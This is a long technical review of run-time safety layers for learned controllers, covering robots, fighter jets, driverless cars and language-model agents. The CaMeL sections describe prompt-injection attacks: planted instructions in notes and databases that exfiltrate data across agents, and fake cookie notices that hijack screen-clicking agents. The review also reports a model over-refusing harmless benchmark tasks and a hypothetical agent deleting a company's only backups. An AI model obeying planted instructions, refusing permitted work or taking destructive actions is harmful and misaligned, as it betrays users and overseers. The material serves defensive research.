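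Such caution would force the car in the braking example to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement, because a pedestrian could walk 6.7 metres in the 3.3 seconds the car takes to stop. A more permissive model of pedestrians would let the car drive normally but might be wrong when somebody runs.

A guarantee also weakens the longer it has to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With an illustrative ε of one in a million and ten steps a second, that bound is 96.5% for an hour and 42% for a day. The reply proposes verifying only a few steps at a time, with a trusted backup that can recover the system, as in a version of Simplex. This makes the proof easier, but the chance of an error in the model still builds up over the day. The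 backup helps only if a monitor detects the error early enough, so the proposal also depends on run-time sensing.

The reply also narrows the proposal's scope. Its author does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain in which to define safety formally, but recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. Engineers can largely describe the important failures of those systems in measurable quantities.

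Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal includes only three of the eight steps they count in conventional safety engineering. It omits, among others, hazard analysis and the check that the safety requirements cover the hazards. The reply's author expects AI tools to help by searching for surprising consequences of a draft specification. The search could expose contradictions and gaps among the things the model describes. But if the model of a city contains no fire engines, the search will not find a robotaxi blocking one. Someone who knows how fire crews work will have to add fire engines to the model.

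## Experiments with learned systems inside safety layers

An experiment on a safety layer is informative when researchers run the same learned system with and without the layer, count the dangerous outcomes in both cases, and measure how much useful work the layer prevents. Terrosi and colleagues did most of this in simulation. Tests on physical machines are more realistic, but they can omit the comparison with the system running without the layer.

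### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tried their Simplex design on two physical machines. The first was a rotary inverted pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole at its end upright. A neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, balanced the pole. The fallback was a standard linear controller.

The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole into an "instability index", which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only after the index had dropped below 0.1. In the published run, a push drove the index to 1, and the fallback rebalanced the pendulum before the network resumed control.

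The Simplex proof requires the monitor to predict what could happen before the next check, but this monitor used only the current state. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because the computer had little time to spare and because they considered their estimate of the recoverable set conservative. They tested the estimate by sampling states at its edge on a simulated pendulum and varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered from every sampled state, though they acknowledge that such sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

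The second machine was a small wheeled rover that had to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Its network set the speed and direction from three distances measured by lidar. As an obstacle got closer, the safety layer capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

| Test of the rover | Published result |
|---|---|
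| Ordinary run | It reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop |
| Constant command to drive at a wall at nearly 3 m/s, its top speed | It stopped before the wall |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of it | The layer triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's top speed to 2 m/s | It reached the end, and the layer capped its speed at several points |

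None of these runs ended in a collision. But Nesti and colleagues don't report how often they repeated each test or what happened without the safety layer, so nobody can calculate how many collisions the layer prevented. If they had run a test four times without a collision, the result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of about half.

The layer was also less independent of the network than it looks. Both used the same lidar distances, so both would have missed any obstacle that the lidar missed. Protection against the side walls also depended partly on the network, the component that the layer was supposed to guard against. In a corridor only two metres wide, large safety zones would have caused many needless stops, so the researchers kept the side zones small and relied on the network's own speed limit of 1 m/s. The simulated attack doubled that limit, although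 the rover still got through.

### Controllers that train with the layer on

Nesti and colleagues trained their networks first and added the safety layer afterwards. Other researchers keep a layer on during training, so that a machine that learns by trial and error does not damage itself. Two earlier methods helped establish this practice. Alshiekh and colleagues presented shielding in 2018, and Phan and colleagues developed Neural Simplex, which uses the layer's interventions to retrain the network.

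A safety layer can prevent a learner's mistakes from having consequences during training, so the learner comes to depend on the layer's corrections. If someone later switches the layer off, the mistakes take effect. Similarly, a software error that had only blown fuses on the Therac-20 killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked the earlier machine's hardware interlocks.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers, or agents, in 88 set-ups, with ten random starting points for each. Some agents had to keep a simulated pendulum within one radian of upright. Others had to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times with the safety layer on and 100 times with it off.

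To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 m/s. The layer enforced a speed limit that fell with distance:

maximum speed in m/s = 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance in metres.

The limit is about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. An agent could therefore obey this limit all the way and still arrive slightly too fast, so the layer did not guarantee a successful docking.

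Success dropped most clearly in two-dimensional docking when the researchers turned off a Simplex layer that simulated its fallback controller to decide when to intervene. The agents had learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy from the results of its own actions. They docked in 92% of attempts with the layer on and 34% with it off. When the researchers penalised agents during training for each intervention, the figures were 73% and 46%.

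The same algorithm and type of layer produced no such drop in other tasks. Penalised agents docked in three dimensions in 89% of attempts with the layer and 92% without it, and the pendulum agents always succeeded with or without it. Within a single set-up, only some random starting points led to dependence on the layer. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent, and that training with a layer always carries this risk.

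Success rates also may not show whether an agent depends on its safety layer. In another version of two-dimensional docking, the monitor used a recoverable set defined in advance. The table gives averages per attempt for agents trained with PPO.

| Training method | Docked, layer on | Docked, layer off | Steps taken, layer off | Steps that broke a safety limit, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 261 | 132 |
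| No layer, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 759 | 1.1 |
| Layer, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 230 | 155 |
| Layer, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 703 | 1.2 |

The agents in the third row docked about as well without the layer, but they broke a safety limit on two-thirds of their steps. When the layer was on, it intervened on 242 of 349 steps, so it had been enforcing the limits for them. The penalised agents in the last row needed about one intervention per attempt and mostly kept within the limits on their own. However, with the layer on, they took 710 steps to finish, twice as many as the unpenalised agents took under the same limits.

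The second row suggests that the penalty did more than the layer to teach safe behaviour, since agents trained without the layer broke the limits just as rarely. Hamilton and colleagues reach the same general conclusion about reward design. But those agents had to break limits during training to learn from the penalty, which is harmless in a simulator but might destroy a real spacecraft.

Another training method recorded the layer's corrected action as though the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way never docked in the version of docking shown in the table, and the layer overrode them on almost every step. On the pendulum, they lasted the full 200 steps with the layer on but averaged only 65 with it off. Agents trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, did not depend on the layer in this way on the pendulum, so the layer alone does not explain the effect.

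These results do not contradict the earlier worry that a controller penalised by a monitor during training learns to exploit whatever the monitor misses. The simulated monitor had the exact state of the spacecraft and an accurate model of its motion, so it left the controller few gaps to exploit. Testing the worry would require a monitor that misses some violations.

Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate other published comparisons. They found that some had given the safe method easier starting positions or had tuned only the safe method's settings. Some had also made the ordinary method learn to recover from crashes that would be unrecoverable in reality. When they removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

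*Learning When to Act* (2026) covers a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor drone. Its controllers chose each command and how long to wait before the next one, because longer waits reduce communication. Without the safety layer and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for the cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 for the drone. A measure of how far the system strayed from its target roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone. The layer therefore improved performance in these tests. But the comparison also removed the layer from training, so it does not show whether the finished controllers depended on it.

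In the same paper, the researchers fixed the waiting time and let the pendulum's controller learn only the commands. The safety layer then intervened on 80.6% of steps, so a conventional controller was doing most of the balancing. If they had reported only whether the pendulum stayed up, the learned controller would have appeared to be doing that work.

### Fixed rules for language-model agents

For an agent that sends emails and edits files, the equivalent of a speed limit is a rule about which tools it may call and with what data. Researchers have tested such rules mainly against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will process. Training can make a model better at ignoring these instructions but does not guarantee that it will.

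Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system expresses security policies as constraints on the agent's observable actions. It does not try to recognise malicious text. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
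2. A second model, which cannot call tools, processes untrusted text, for example by summarising a document.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against fixed policies.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague the notes from a meeting, and an attacker has added "also forward the payroll file" to the notes. The planning model writes the program before anything opens the notes and never receives their contents, so the program has no step that forwards a payroll file, and the planted sentence cannot add one. But if the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, the attacker could substitute another address. A policy against sending private data to unauthorised people would have to stop that.

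CaMeL uses two learned models, but its interpreter and policies are not learned. Its guarantee that untrusted text cannot add new actions therefore does not depend on how either model was trained, just as the Simplex guarantee does not depend on the quality of the learned controller.

CaMeL makes agents less capable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that agents using it complete 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The paper gives no figure for the same agent without CaMeL, so we can't tell from this number alone how much capability is lost. A newer study makes that comparison and also shows a gap in the original design.

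### From one agent to several

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected three agents and protected each with CaMeL. They asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to someone called Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The first agent fetched the data and a coordinating agent summarized it, and neither followed the planted instruction. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into a written request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's definition of a system failure because each agent met its own requirements.

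The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for written instructions and one for data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Since each agent plans only from trusted instructions, the whole system's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

To measure the drawbacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked cases for each model in each set-up.

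| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0 |

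No attack succeeded on any model with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that had got past CaMeL in the individual agents had passed from one agent to another the same way the applicants' data did, so multi-CaMeL corrected the fault it was designed to correct.

The protection greatly reduced task completion for the models most vulnerable to attack. GPT-4.1 completed fewer than a third as many tasks with multi-CaMeL as without protection. If 1% of its tasks contained an attack, about 150 tasks would go unfinished for every attack that multi-CaMeL prevented. That could be worthwhile for an agent with access to a bank account, but it would be hard to justify for one that sorts newsletters.

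GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the layer lowered its task completion by about 21 percentage points and prevented no successful attacks. Removing the layer on that evidence would be rash. Even for attacks like those in the benchmark, 949 cases without a success are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. Real attackers can also adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model included.

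Fable 5's figures need qualifying because it often refused harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% unprotected and 84.4% with either form of CaMeL. On a second benchmark, which had 112 industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced Fable 5's completion rate from 88.4% to 67.9% and GPT-5.5's from 87.5% to 79.5%. Completion rates generally fell less for stronger models, but not in every comparison.

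Most unfinished tasks failed because the planning model must commit to a plan before it has any results. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected file can decide to open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already included a step for it. In some maintenance tasks, one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program continued with the wrong data. The rule that kept hostile instructions out also removed a chance to notice ordinary mistakes like this one.

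Among the other successors, *CaMeLoT* checks a plan against rules about the order of events before the plan runs. *SPA* (2026) handles agents that keep data from one request to the next, and it keeps the labels on that data too. Without the labels, an instruction planted during one request could take effect during a later one.

### Attacks and mistakes outside the guarantee

Under CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which branch of a program the agent follows. If the program contains one action for a positive reply and another for a negative one, an attacker who writes the reply can choose between them. CaMeL limits the attacker to actions already in the program, but some of those may do harm.

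This weakness is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planning model never receives the screen, so its programs have to cover everything that might appear there. They contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. A separate vision model examines the screen, answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and locates the button to click.

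The researchers exploited that routine by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already had a step for finding and clicking cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website, even though no instruction had entered the program. A check against the page's underlying code caught the trick in simple banners but not in more elaborate ones. A second vision model, used as a cross-check, struggled to block fake notices without also blocking real ones. A subtler attack that altered an advertisement's pixels got past the strongest check the researchers tried.

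Policies on data are little help when the commands are clicks on a screen. A fixed rule can check the recipient of a send_email command against a list, but a click at a certain position might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is there. The rule would first have to establish what the click means, and so would again depend on learned perception.

These agents also lost much of their ability under isolation. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation, it completed 31 with its first program and 62 if success by any of five programs counts. The headline figure of 57% of performance retained is based on the 62 tasks. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that this is an upper bound, because it assumes that something can pick out the successful program. They also report an improvement of up to 19% for a smaller open model, but this counts the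 best of three programs. With its first program alone, that model completed slightly fewer tasks than it had without isolation.

Several other gaps concern CaMeL's assumptions and its code.

- CaMeL trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller point out that someone could trick a user into pasting in a malicious one.
- It does not inspect what the agent tells the user. A summary could repeat a planted instruction, and the user might follow it.
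- Secrets can leak through side effects. If a program calls a website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can count the calls.
- The interpreter can lose track of where a value came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept a criticism that it may label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. Their argument for multi-CaMeL assumes that this tracking is correct, so a program could break the rule in practice.

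Harm can also occur without an attacker. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent with permission to free up space on a company's disks. It finds a folder of backups named "active", takes this to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. A rule against deleting that folder would have prevented the loss, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

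He and Yu propose a panel of different AI models to judge each risky change before it happens. In trials based on 500 invented scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, while a single model approved 18.5%. Typical delays ranged from about 1.5 to 4 seconds. Because the panel's models are learned, the result supports learned checks for hazards that fixed rules do not cover. A fixed ban on deleting known critical files remains just as useful, and a system could use it alongside the panel.

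### When the simulator and the monitor share a model

In the docking experiments, the safety layer and the simulator used the same model of how the spacecraft moves, and the monitor received the exact position and speed. A failure with the layer on could therefore have exposed a programming error or a badly chosen limit, but not a wrong model of the spacecraft or a faulty sensor. Hamilton and colleagues leave noisy measurements and the transfer to real machines for future work.

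The braking car from the earlier proofs shows what such a test can miss. Suppose the simulator and the monitor both assume a dry road, and the car stops in time in every one of a million simulated runs. At 95% confidence, this puts the collision rate below about three in a million, but only for dry roads. The car would still hit the obstacle on ice, and more runs of the same simulator would tighten the bound without revealing that collision.

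A test can leave out perception in the same way. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into the explicit description of objects and distances that monitors rely on. If the simulator supplies that description directly, the monitor is never tested on a pedestrian the network missed. For the same reason, they do not accept a strong benchmark score for one component as evidence that the whole system is safe.

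In tests of language-model agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues both ran CaMeL without data policies, because a choice of policies would have been arbitrary or hard to apply. Their results therefore don't show whether a company could write good policies or label its data correctly. The researchers also had to add exact descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planning model cannot look at a result and adjust. In real use, a supplier might change a tool's output without updating the description.

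An experimenter can test these premises by deliberately breaking them. For the car, the experimenter could weaken the simulated brakes, delay the sensor readings or delete a pedestrian from the monitor's input, and record how large a change makes the layer fail. The 5% variation in Nesti and colleagues' pendulum model is a small test of this kind. In the car example, ice halves the braking, a change ten times as large.

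Physical tests include some of these errors even if nobody anticipated them. The rover's wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so Nesti and colleagues set its speed limits by experiment, and those limits reflect real friction only on that floor.

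## Safety layers in service and in technical standards

Several types of US fighter aircraft carry a safety layer that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. It supervises a human rather than a learned controller, but it has worked in service for years, and pilots can switch it off if they find it annoying.

### How fighters avoid the ground

In a "controlled flight into terrain", a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot act. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, or lost track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

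The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and Lockheed Martin spent nearly thirty years developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. Skoog (2009) describes its decision logic in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*.

1. The system takes the aircraft's position and motion from the existing navigation equipment, so it needs no extra sensors.
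2. It scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point in each band of distance, which gives a simple profile of the ground.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery: a short delay, a roll to wings level with a 5-g pull, and then a climb.
4. If that path touches the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

This is the Simplex rule with a simulated fallback. The pilot keeps control as long as the recovery would still clear the ground. The monitor's decision does not depend on why the aircraft is diving, so the same rule would work if a neural network were flying.

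A rough calculation shows why the system predicts a path instead of using a fixed minimum height. Let *v* be the speed, *t* the time before the pull takes effect, θ the dive angle and *a* the acceleration that bends the path upwards. Then

height lost ≈ vt sin θ + (v<sup>2</sup>/a)(1 − cos θ).

This example uses invented values of v = 200 m/s and t = 1 s, and *a* is about 4 g because gravity cancels roughly 1 g of the 5 g pull-up. The aircraft then loses about 240 m of altitude recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 680 m recovering from a 60-degree dive. A fixed limit of 680 m would be right for the steep dive but would intervene more than four seconds too early in the shallow one.

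The accuracy of the prediction depends on the map, the navigation data and the model of the aircraft. Skoog's test plan measured the errors from the map, the navigation data and the autopilot separately. The system also checks its own integrity, and should manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Doing nothing is tolerable when the data are doubtful, because a conscious pilot is usually at the controls. Ariane 5 had no pilot to take over when its inertial units shut down.

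### Keeping needless interventions rare

Earlier systems mostly warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that this was not enough, because warnings are prone to false alarms and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them.

The developers of Auto GCAS gave it three aims in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense even for a system built to prevent collisions, because an abrupt pull-up can itself be dangerous, for example in close formation, and pilots may switch off a system that gets in their way, losing its protection.

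To find out what pilots would accept, the developers had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The system has to act between the moment when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the aircraft's best recovery would just clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call the resulting period a "nuisance budget".

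Measuring the budget in time was new, because earlier work had used height above the ground. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms in the car that crashed in Arizona, but they built in a one-second delay regardless of how much time was left.

The developers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident in the historical record, rather than every crash. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose main reason for trusting the system was that it avoids false alarms. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so that it does not surprise the pilot. The researchers warn that pilots could misuse this cue to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, which would reduce the safety the system adds.

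Engineers kept adjusting the predicted paths, recoveries and height margins after the main tests, both to protect the aircraft in more situations and to reduce nuisance, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

### Counting the saves

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. At 95% confidence, that puts the failure rate below about 0.2% per recovery in conditions like those of the tests, which were somewhat gentler than a real emergency. Skoog's plan for smooth terrain gave crews at least four seconds at first to recover manually if the system failed, and never less than 1.5 seconds.

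One of the best-known Auto GCAS saves in service happened over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor called "recover" over the radio several times. According to Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright when the student woke and started to pull up.

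The number of saves differs by source. AFRL credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft between 2014 and July 2020, while Lockheed Martin's page lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. For the F-22, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center counted it as a save because he had not realised he was descending and would probably have hit the water or gone below the minimum height.

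Counting a save therefore requires a judgement about what would have happened without the layer. The total could be wrong by a few without changing the conclusion that the layer has saved lives, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has very little chance of surviving without it.

A count of saves also does not give a rate. The programme itself nearly ended because of an analysis with the same flaw. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis in 2003 and found that its figures had no denominators. He told Shapiro that when he added flying hours, it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or could not react at all. The best evidence now would be a comparison of ground collisions per flying hour with and without the system. Popular Science reported that about a third of the Air Force's F-16s did not have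 it, so such a comparison should be possible, although those aircraft may fly different missions.

Moving the layer to another aircraft raises the Ariane problem again, because a prediction based on an F-16's pull-up would be wrong for a heavier or less agile aircraft even if the code worked as before. Skoog describes the recovery model as easy to tailor to different aircraft, but engineers still have to tailor and test it for each one. The F-22's version uses a fixed floor that the pilot sets, whereas those on the F-16 and F-35 follow the terrain. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to two more types.

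### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to imitate other aircraft and test new flight controls. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights in December 2022 in which learned controllers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents.

The safety layer was much older than the controllers. The Air Current reports that the layer's "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the layer disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run learned models but left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots",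 yet the school rated all these tests low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

The trips work partly because the experiments stay well inside the aircraft's limits. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that the system confines experiments to part of the F-16's full range of flight conditions. The rest of that range gives the safety pilot room to recover. In the terms of the Simplex proof, the designers chose a recoverable set with a generous margin and accepted that the learned controller could not use all of the aircraft's performance.

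This arrangement provides good evidence that safety layers let developers change a learned controller quickly. An official on one of the programmes said that the team could update its controllers from flight data and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness problems. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Repeating a full safety argument for each change would have been impractical.

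There is much less evidence that the layer prevented accidents. In 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots, and Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the controller. That is encouraging about the controllers, but it did not test the switch. Kohler does not report the number of automatic trips. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reported no major issues in the earlier flights but some differences from simulation.

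A human fallback also has limits at these speeds. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. Limits on the X-62A's own flight do not necessarily keep it away from another aircraft. When Hobbs and colleagues planned a test in which a neural network would join a formation, they added a separate layer to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft within its airspace, with the trips and the safety pilot as backups.

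### A filter that shares control

A safety trip ends the experiment each time it acts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler layer, which they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It draws on the theory of control barrier functions but does not solve an optimisation problem at each step. Instead, it simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest safety margin *m* anywhere along it. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

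command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e<sup>−βm</sup>.

The constant β sets how early the layer intervenes. With β = 1, the backup contributes 5% of the command when the margin is 3, half when it is 0.7, and all of it when the margin reaches zero. The pilot feels a gradual loss of influence near a limit and no loss far from it.

The researchers flew 14 tests over five flights, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot repeatedly tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the layer kept the aircraft between them. The researchers report success in all 14 tests.

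The layer limited g-force by capping the commanded load at 4 g. In the researchers' model of the aircraft, a capped command can never produce a load above the cap, but the real aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the movement of the control surfaces. The overshoot was harmless, and a slightly lower cap would have kept the load within 4 g. Still, it is a measured example of a guarantee that held in the model failing slightly on a real aircraft. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and left out the wind.

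These flights tested the filter with a human pilot trying to break the limits, not with a learned controller. Such a pilot is a reasonable substitute for a badly behaved network, although a network might change its commands faster or more erratically than a person can. The X-62A's flights with learned controllers used a safety layer that switches, whereas this filter blends.

### Driverless cars

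An aircraft's main dangers at altitude are easy to express in terms of height, speed and load. A driverless car also has to deal with people, signs and other traffic, and Waymo has used learned components in its safety layer to do so. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes "an independent onboard validation layer" that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a hard backstop if a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

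Waymo calls its safety layer "AI-based" and says that it incorporates reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The physical limits and traffic laws come from outside the network, but learned components help judge whether a path complies with them. The layer is therefore separate from the system it checks but still partly learned. Its value depends on how much its failures differ from that system's, and particularly on whether it detects nearby objects independently.

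Waymo says it uses the layer because it distrusts pure end-to-end driving, in which one model turns raw images directly into steering commands. It is hard to tell how such a model reaches a decision, and Waymo considers the layer non-negotiable for cars with no human driver. But it accepts part of the case for end-to-end models. It has replaced many small modules with a few large ones, because the small ones became impossible to maintain and because large models can learn from data what matters instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

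Openpilot, which is closer to the end-to-end approach, can use the simpler panda device because a driver can correct dangerous commands that the device doesn't block. A driverless car needs a safety layer that detects them itself.

| Layer | What it supervises | Learned parts in the layer | What happens when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A human pilot | None described | The autopilot pulls up |
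| X-62A safety trips | Learned or conventional test controllers | None described | The aircraft steadies and a safety pilot takes over |
| The blending filter on the X-62A | A human pilot, in the flights so far described | None; it uses equations of motion | A backup turn gains influence |
| Panda, in openpilot | Learned steering | None | It blocks or limits commands, and the driver corrects |
| Waymo's validation layer | A learned driving system | Yes, alongside physical limits and traffic laws | It stops the proposed path |

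The layers without learned parts all use quantities that instruments or a stored map can supply, or rely on a person for the rest. Waymo cannot get much of what happens on a street from instruments or a stored map, and it cannot rely on a person to supply it.

### What a fleet's record can and cannot show

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver and says its safety data show that its cars already make roads safer. Comparing the cars with human drivers can test that claim for the service as a whole, but it cannot show how much the validation layer contributes, because every car in the fleet has one.

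Comparing a fleet's safety record with that of human drivers does not show how much the safety layer contributes. In one hypothetical fleet, the driving system proposes one dangerous path per million miles and the layer stops half of them. In another, the system proposes ten and the layer stops 95%. Both fleets have one dangerous event every two million miles, so they would look equally safe beside human drivers. But removing the layer would double the rate in the first fleet and multiply it by twenty in the second. Sensors, maps, the choice of roads and the decision not to drive in bad weather would also affect the totals.

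A developer could separate these effects without removing the layer from cars on public roads. It could record every path the layer stopped and simulate what would have followed, as Volvo did for City Safety after the Arizona crash. The simulation would need other road users to behave realistically. Waymo says of its own testing that the other cars in a replay of recorded traffic do not react to the driving system.

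Some failures barely appear in crash statistics. Suppose a driverless car enters a stretch of motorway that a road crew has closed. The lanes ahead are empty, the car's speed is legal and it has ample room to brake, so a rule against imminent collisions would not trigger. The danger comes later, from workers, machinery or a missing road surface. If the car leaves the closed section without hitting anything, the injury total does not change.

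Road closures are harder to detect than to write a rule for, which reverses the usual difficulty. The monitor has to recognise a closure from cones, a temporary sign or an officer's hand signals, and a detailed map may make this harder by showing the road as open. Waymo treats its maps as one input among several and relies on the onboard computer to detect sudden changes such as detours and temporary stop signs. It uses models trained on both images and language to interpret scenes like an officer directing traffic. The response is difficult too, since a car that stops at the entrance to a closed road may block the crew or get hit from behind. A safety layer for closures should therefore act early, while the car can still take another route, whereas an emergency brake acts at the last moment.

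### What the standards ask for

ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, is the aviation standard closest to the Simplex architecture, and it calls its design run-time assurance. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, presents a design based on the standard for an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A monitor checks the network's outputs and other signals, and a switch can replace the network with a fallback, such as stopping the aircraft and calling a remote operator.

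Their example shows how many engineering decisions the standard's architecture leaves open. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees off course for about ten seconds. The delay avoids false alarms from brief errors, but at 10 m/s the aircraft would move about 17 metres sideways before the alarm. The limit on distance from the centre line also has to be chosen carefully. In simulations with varied starting positions, almost no run stayed within 30 feet of the line, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. A 30-foot limit would have triggered in almost every run, while a very wide one might let the aircraft leave the runway.

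He and colleagues used a learned statistical model during development to find such limits, which the monitor then applied as fixed logical formulas. The monitor could also use independent data, such as readings from a second sensor. These data are essential if an insect on the lens makes the network output a small error when the actual error is large, because a range check on that output would pass.

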